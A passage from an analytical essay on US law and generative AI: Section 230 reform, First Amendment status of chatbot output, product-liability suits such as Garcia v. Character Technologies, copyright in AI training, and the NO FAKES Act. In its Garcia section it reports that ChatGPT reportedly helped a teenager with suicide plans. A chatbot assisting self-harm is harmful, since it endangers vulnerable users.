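The more serious objection was to the word "involves." Many ordinary services now have generative features that translate posts, caption videos or suggest replies. If a reader writes a libelous comment in Spanish and a news site's software translates it accurately into English, the accusation is the reader's. But a claim over the English version involves the site's use of generative AI, so the site would lose its protection. Companies would also lose protection for the review written to order and the accurate summary. The bill would have changed least for invented crimes,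 because a company probably has no protection there already. It would therefore mostly have affected speech whose objectionable part came from a person.

The Copia Institute signed a coalition letter that opposed the bill and made this objection to its breadth. Signing it does not commit Copia, or Gellis, to the view that Section 230 covers everything a chatbot writes, because someone who agrees with Perault could also think the bill too broad. According to Techdirt, Gellis has argued that nearly every proposal to reform Section 230 would have the same effect as repealing it. Her claim overstates the bill's likely effect on a site whose AI features had nothing to do with the disputed post, but it is closer to the truth for a service that runs every post through a generative model.

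The bill never reached a recorded vote. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

Hawley and Durbin then introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Even without a new statute, platforms that merely add AI tools may be at risk. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* pointed out that a site that helps users write their posts could lose protection for those posts, because the user is no longer the only author.

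### Whether the output is protected speech

A company that Section 230 doesn't protect can still raise a First Amendment defense. That defense depends on whether the output is speech and whose rights a lawsuit or regulation would restrict, whereas Section 230 protection depends on who provided the information.

Barthold (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, made one of the fullest arguments for protection in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. He relied on two doctrines. The first is the right to receive information, which readers have whatever the source, and which Gellis uses in her copyright arguments. The second is editorial control, which he said AI companies exercise when they select training data, set objectives for a model's behavior and design its guardrails.

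EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, gave an example of such control in a court brief. During training, a company can instruct human raters to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change and mark down answers that deny it, or to do the reverse. The model's answers about the climate then partly reflect that choice. The groups added that a user's instructions also shape the output.

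This evidence is awkward for a company that also wants Section 230 protection. The more its choices shape an answer, the harder it is to claim that somebody else provided the information, even though those choices strengthen its claim to be a speaker. Judge Shwartz used the same tension against TikTok in *Anderson*. The right to receive information avoids this problem because it protects the reader without making the company the author.

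Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model produces text. The model has no constitutional rights. The company built it to produce almost any statement, including opinions that no one at the company has considered or endorsed. Salib compared the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own expression. He argued that the answer isn't the user's speech either, just as a friend's reply isn't the speech of the person who asked the question.

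His argument is strongest for unexpected answers, such as the charge against Walters, and weaker where a company has trained a model to take a position. If only speakers' rights counted, his argument would also let a legislature forbid chatbots to criticize the government. Such a law would plainly aim to control what citizens read, so the right to receive information is the harder part of Barthold's case to answer.

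Thayer (2026) gave a different reason for weaker protection in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that chatbots are not "modern public squares" like social media because they respond to individual users, and that legislatures may therefore require accounts, age verification and parental oversight. But the First Amendment also protects private letters, which are not public squares either. Thayer's argument is stronger where he relies on recent Supreme Court decisions that upheld age checks for pornography sites and the forced sale of TikTok.

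First Amendment protection would not make AI companies immune from liability. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, observed that the law can still punish output the amendment does not cover, such as some false statements about people. *Walters* fits that view, since Cason treated the case as a libel claim and applied the usual constitutional limits.

### Garcia and the turn to product liability

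The leading ruling on the speech question came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service on which users talk to fictional characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on the service. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment.

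In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did not hold that chatbot output is never speech, though reports of the case often suggest she did.

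Conway also let Garcia's claims over defective design and failure to warn go forward. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects such as a failure to confirm users' ages, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." A commentary reposted as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* approved of that distinction but drew attention to the word "expressions," which is hard to reconcile with her doubts about whether the output was speech.

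Her distinction follows an older case about a book. In 1988 two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe. They sued the publisher, partly on the theory that the book was a defective product. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher in 1991, holding that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) uses the case as a parallel for chatbots.

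The opinion is less helpful to AI companies than its result. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too. The publisher had also printed somebody else's work, whereas an AI company builds the system that writes the answer. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom from a photograph is a product.

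Claims over missing age checks avoid much of this difficulty, and some courts have also allowed design claims to proceed despite Section 230. But causation is harder to prove, because a parent who blames a missing age check has to explain why using the chatbot hurt the child, and that explanation usually depends on what the chatbot wrote. Judge Halligan noticed a similar dependence on content in the Buffalo cases. In a case like Garcia's, the content is at least closer to the harm than it was in Buffalo, because the chatbot wrote to the person who died and no independent killer was involved.

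Garcia and the company settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. By then, other plaintiffs had filed similar suits. Norwick (2026), in *AI and Online Child-Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference*, counted more than 20 lawsuits within a year that blamed chatbots for psychological harm and teenage suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed his suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Techdirt, ChatGPT at first tried to reassure him but later helped him with his plans. Techdirt also warned in the same article that demands for liability could lead AI companies to monitor their users' private conversations. That is a real risk, but it is more a reason to choose the remedy carefully than to have none.

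As of late 2026, American law on both defenses remains unsettled. The court decided *Walters* on libel law, and the parties settled *Garcia*. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) described the application of Section 230 to generative AI as "hotly debated," and EFF called it a grey area.

States are regulating chatbots without waiting for the courts. In October 2025, California enacted a law requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit material they show to minors, Bloomberg Government reported. Those duties depend on what a chatbot writes, so a judge who hears a challenge to them will find it harder than Conway did to postpone the speech question.

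## Copyright in AI training and rights over a person's likeness

The right to receive information protects someone who reads a chatbot's answer. Gellis has also applied it to the books, articles and pictures used to train a model. In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, began a study of copyright and AI. It asked whether developers should need an owner's consent before training on a work, or whether owners should have a way to object. Penn Libraries explained that if training infringes copyright, developers would need permission from millions of owners. If it does not, owners could not stop developers from using their works to build tools that may imitate them.

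The Copia Institute rejected both options in a comment dated October 30, 2023, which Gellis signed as its lawyer. It said copyright owners should have no right to keep their works out of training.

### Reading with software

According to the comment, a copyright owner's exclusive rights cover creating and performing works, not reading them. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress, and the public gets that benefit by reading what authors write. In the comment's view, a copyright law that let owners forbid reading would therefore defeat its own purpose. It would also violate the right to read, which is the First Amendment right to receive information and ideas.

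People may also read with tools. Nobody can listen to a record without a record player, and a blind person might need a screen reader to speak text aloud. Gellis and Copia argued that if the developers of an AI system may read a set of works themselves, they may have software read the works for them.

The last step in the argument is that someone who may use a screen reader on one work may use it on many, because a ban on reading many works with a tool would undermine the right to read even one that way. Training is software reading many works for the people who build the model, so by this argument it needs no permission. This step is weaker than the others, because a library can refuse to let a visitor copy every book on its shelves without threatening anyone's right to photocopy one chapter.

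Copia filed a reply comment a little over a month later, which Techdirt summarized in *The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office Again*. Copia argued that neither volume nor speed should turn lawful reading into infringement, because the law doesn't punish people for reading more than their neighbors, and a record company can't forbid a listener to play an LP at 45 rpm. It also argued that a developer's profits don't matter, because copyright doesn't guarantee owners all the money that someone makes from a work. To address the worry that companies will learn from other people's works for free and then restrict use of the results, Copia suggested leaving AI output in the public domain, where anyone may use it.

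The reply comment also argued that copyright is a poor remedy for AI's other harms. If an employer's software discriminates against job applicants, copyright law does not address it, and restricting the training data could make the bias worse. Worse bias is plausible if developers respond by training mostly on old works whose copyrights have expired. But more data does not remove bias by itself, since a larger collection can repeat the same prejudice more often.

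### Fair use as a fallback

AI companies usually defend training as fair use, which allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. The comment accepted that training is fair use "at minimum" but considered even that a concession, because fair use excuses what would otherwise infringe. If a developer needs that excuse, reading with a tool can be infringement in some other case, and owners gain a power over reading that copyright was never supposed to give them.

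Fair use depends heavily on facts, so a developer may have to pay for discovery before winning. If copyright did not apply to training at all, a judge could dismiss the case at the start, which is a further practical advantage that the comment does not mention. In 2020, Gellis saw the same benefit in Section 230.

The Supreme Court, however, treats fair use as one of the main ways copyright law accommodates the First Amendment. Gellis relied on that view in a December 2023 brief for Copia supporting the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that four publishers had sued for lending scanned books online. She wrote that fair use "helps vindicate the First Amendment values" in copyright law. The brief and the comment are consistent only if training falls outside copyright altogether, so that fair use never arises.

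The Internet Archive had a stronger claim to the right to read than an AI company does, because people were reading its books. Even so, the Second Circuit upheld most of the ruling against it on September 4, 2024, as White reported. An AI company can point out that it does not give the public whole books, which helps it under fair use. But the decision makes it unlikely that judges will accept the right to read as a reason to skip the fair use analysis.

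### Whether training is only reading

The strongest objection to the comment is that training makes copies. A developer has to download a book and convert it into a form that software can process, and often keeps it in a data set. Federal law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, a right missing from the comment's description of the exclusive rights. Copyright may well not control reading, but that doesn't show that training involves only reading.

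Copia's best reply is an analogy to screen readers, which also have to copy text to process it. The comment refers to a "right to format shift," meaning a right to convert a work into a form one can use. However, American courts have protected this kind of copying through fair use. In 2014, the Second Circuit held that it was fair use for university libraries to give digital copies to readers with print disabilities. The analogy therefore supports Copia's fallback argument, fair use, better than its main argument.

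In May 2025, the Copyright Office reported that AI training may not always be fair use and that developers may sometimes need licenses, according to Moreno's *AI Training May Need Licensing, Copyright Office Says* (2025). The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, observing that a student could not copy all the books in a library to educate himself. In the same proceeding, the Association of American Publishers' *Publishers Submit Reply Comments to Copyright Office in Artificial Intelligence Proceeding* had opposed a "free pass" for mass copying. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs* replied that finding copyright owners and getting their permission is daunting for the wealthiest companies and impossible for smaller ones.

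The report does not bind any court. The Copyright Society noted that the Office released it as a "pre-publication version." The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress just before the release and Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, just after. Perlmutter sued over her dismissal.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training did not have to decide whether training is a form of reading. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a question and several passages. The drafters framed the questions using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. A trial judge held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes.

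Ross had argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it had converted into numerical data. This argument came closer than any other in the leading cases to Copia's idea of software that merely consumes a work. The trial judge rejected the defense, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. On appeal, Ross no longer disputed that its contractors had copied the headnotes.

The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw.

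Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens AI companies generally. Authors Alliance argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

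The decision hurts Copia's position less than the result suggests. Ross's software generated no new text. People read the headnotes and reused their wording in new documents, which even on Copia's account is closer to writing than to reading. Still, the panel showed no interest in a special rule for AI. The appeal came before the lawsuit ended, so the rest of the case remains for the trial court.

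### Pirated books and remembered passages

Copia does not appear to have filed a brief in *Ross* or in the two main cases about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EFF filed in all three. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz* came closest to Copia's view. Authors had sued Anthropic for using their books to train its chatbot Claude. Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative" (quoted in Sookman 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). He also compared the authors' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competing books, according to *A Major Risk to AI Development Just Decreased*.

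Alsup also ruled that Anthropic could scan the printed books it had bought but had no right to build a permanent library of copies taken from pirate sites. This challenges the whole argument's assumption that the reader has lawful access to the work. The comment refers to tools for consuming works to which people "would otherwise be entitled," and the Internet Archive brief stresses that the library had obtained its books legally. Neither filing defends piracy, and a right to read with software does not imply a right to a free copy.

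That distinction was expensive for Anthropic, which agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, according to *LLM / Copyright* (2026), a litigation digest. The digest adds that the case had passed to a new judge by May 2026. Because the parties settled, an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's ruling on training.

A model that can reproduce a long memorized passage from a book has arguably kept a copy, which undercuts the claim that the software only read the book. Copia's answer is to separate training from use. In its comment, it warned against letting concerns about what AI produces determine the rules for how developers build it. This separation works when the complaint is about a particular output, since a court can hold the company liable for that output without restricting training. It works less well if the model itself contains the passage, because the copy exists before anyone prompts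 the model.

A reader raised this point by comparing a model to a compressed file, in a comment under Techdirt's article on the reply comment. Masnick answered that models don't store works that way, and that even if they did, courts had allowed search engines to keep full copies of web pages. The second answer is good, but those courts relied on fair use.

*Bartz* did not settle the matter because the authors challenged only what went into the model, not what came out, as IP Update pointed out. Other plaintiffs have challenged outputs. In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, according to Sookman, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that claims that OpenAI's outputs infringe copyright could go forward. The judge had to decide only whether the claims were legally tenable at that stage.

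### Harm to the market for books

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its models and lost. But Peters's *Meta’s AI copyright win comes with a warning about fair use* reports that Chhabria was still not convinced that such training is fair use. He worried that a model could flood the market with competing works. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren failed because one person with a model can produce far more books than any child who learns to write.

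This is a serious problem for the reply comment, which dealt with the speed and volume of reading, because Chhabria was worried about the speed and volume of the writing that comes afterward. Leaving AI output in the public domain would not help much, since a free novel can take sales from a human novelist at least as easily as a copyrighted one. Some output is already free for anyone to copy, because a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

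Gellis made a better argument in the Internet Archive brief. She objected that the trial judge had relied on "assumption rather than evidence" of harm to publishers, and argued that copyright owners should have to justify keeping books from readers. That would reverse the usual rule that defendants must prove fair use. In practice, though, the authors in *Kadrey* lost largely because they had not produced meaningful evidence that Meta's models would dilute the market for their books. Other authors may produce such evidence. Market harm was much easier for Thomson Reuters to show, because Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms switched.

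The order in *Kadrey* also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) cautioned that neither *Kadrey* nor *Bartz* broadly protects companies that acquire their data unlawfully.

Copia's main position was that AI training is beyond copyright's reach. The judges in all three cases disagreed, at least implicitly, by asking whether training was fair use. Developers have had some success arguing that it was, a position Copia accepted only as a minimum.

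### The NO FAKES Act

Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the singer's voice, so it gives her no claim against software that imitates her. The NO FAKES Act would create a separate federal right for every individual to control the use of their voice or likeness in a digital replica, meaning a highly realistic computer-generated version that people can readily identify. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in 2024 and have revised it since.

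The 2025 version of the No FAKES Act would let the right over a person's likeness last for up to 70 years after death and pass to heirs, according to FIRE, a free speech group. People could sue those who share an unauthorized replica and the companies that make such replicas possible. The law professor Rothman (2025) warned in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* that the bill could also cause people to lose control of their own digital likenesses. People can license the right to a record company or a studio, which may end up controlling it.

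Section 230 would not protect a site that hosts a replica posted by a user, because the bill creates an intellectual property right and Section 230 exempts intellectual property law. The 2025 text stated this expressly. The bill would change the law most in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit reads the exemption to cover only federal intellectual property. A site there can now use Section 230 against a claim under a state's right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of one's identity. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2021 and let a television newscaster sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph.

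In place of Section 230, the bill offers a notice and takedown system, under which a service avoids liability if it disables access to a replica after receiving a complaint. EFF objected that the bill has fewer safeguards than the DMCA, and that services would install automatic filters because they would have to remove "all instances" of the material.

Gellis does not appear to have published a criticism of the NO FAKES Act, but the *Gonzalez* brief's objection to removal on a bare accusation would apply closely to it. In the Internet Archive brief, she made the related complaint that the court had taken books from readers on "the most meager of showings."

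If a comedian uses a cloned voice to mock a senator and the senator's office complains to the site hosting the clip, the site has to decide whether the clip is a replica under the act and whether an exception applies. Removing the clip protects it from liability to the senator, but it may have to pay damages if it keeps the clip and has guessed wrong. A filter that then looks for every copy could also remove a news report that plays a few seconds of the clip to explain the dispute.

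The exceptions are meant to prevent this, but the Cato Institute (2026) argued that they form a closed list and that phrases such as "consistent with the public interest" add limits that the First Amendment does not contain. A site would have to apply those phrases to videos it knows nothing about, which is harder than checking whether an uploaded song matches a recording. ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) supported the bill but called for a narrower definition of a replica to avoid unintended effects on games.

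Supporters answer that people need something faster and more reliable than current law. There is no federal right of publicity, and state laws differ widely. The Copyright Office recommended a federal statute in July 2024 after finding existing protection inadequate. *The NO FAKES Act is a Necessary First Step to Uniform Protection*, published by the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, argued that most people harmed by deepfakes have little or no legal relief. Critics reply that victims can already sue under several laws, but the University of Akron's *NO FAKES Act* argued that this is beside the point because the bill's main addition is a takedown system. A singer may have a valid claim against whoever cloned her voice but be unable to find that person.

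This is the same weakness that Section 230 has in libel cases with anonymous posters, and Gellis's reasoning does not remove it. Congress has separately addressed one of the worst forms of the problem through the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The remaining cases are mostly impersonation, fraud and imitation of performers. These cause real injuries, but they are harder to tell apart from parody and commentary, so the case for removal without a court's involvement is weaker.

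The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act on June 18 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Blackburn said that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass" to exploit people's voices and likenesses (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). On September 30, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).
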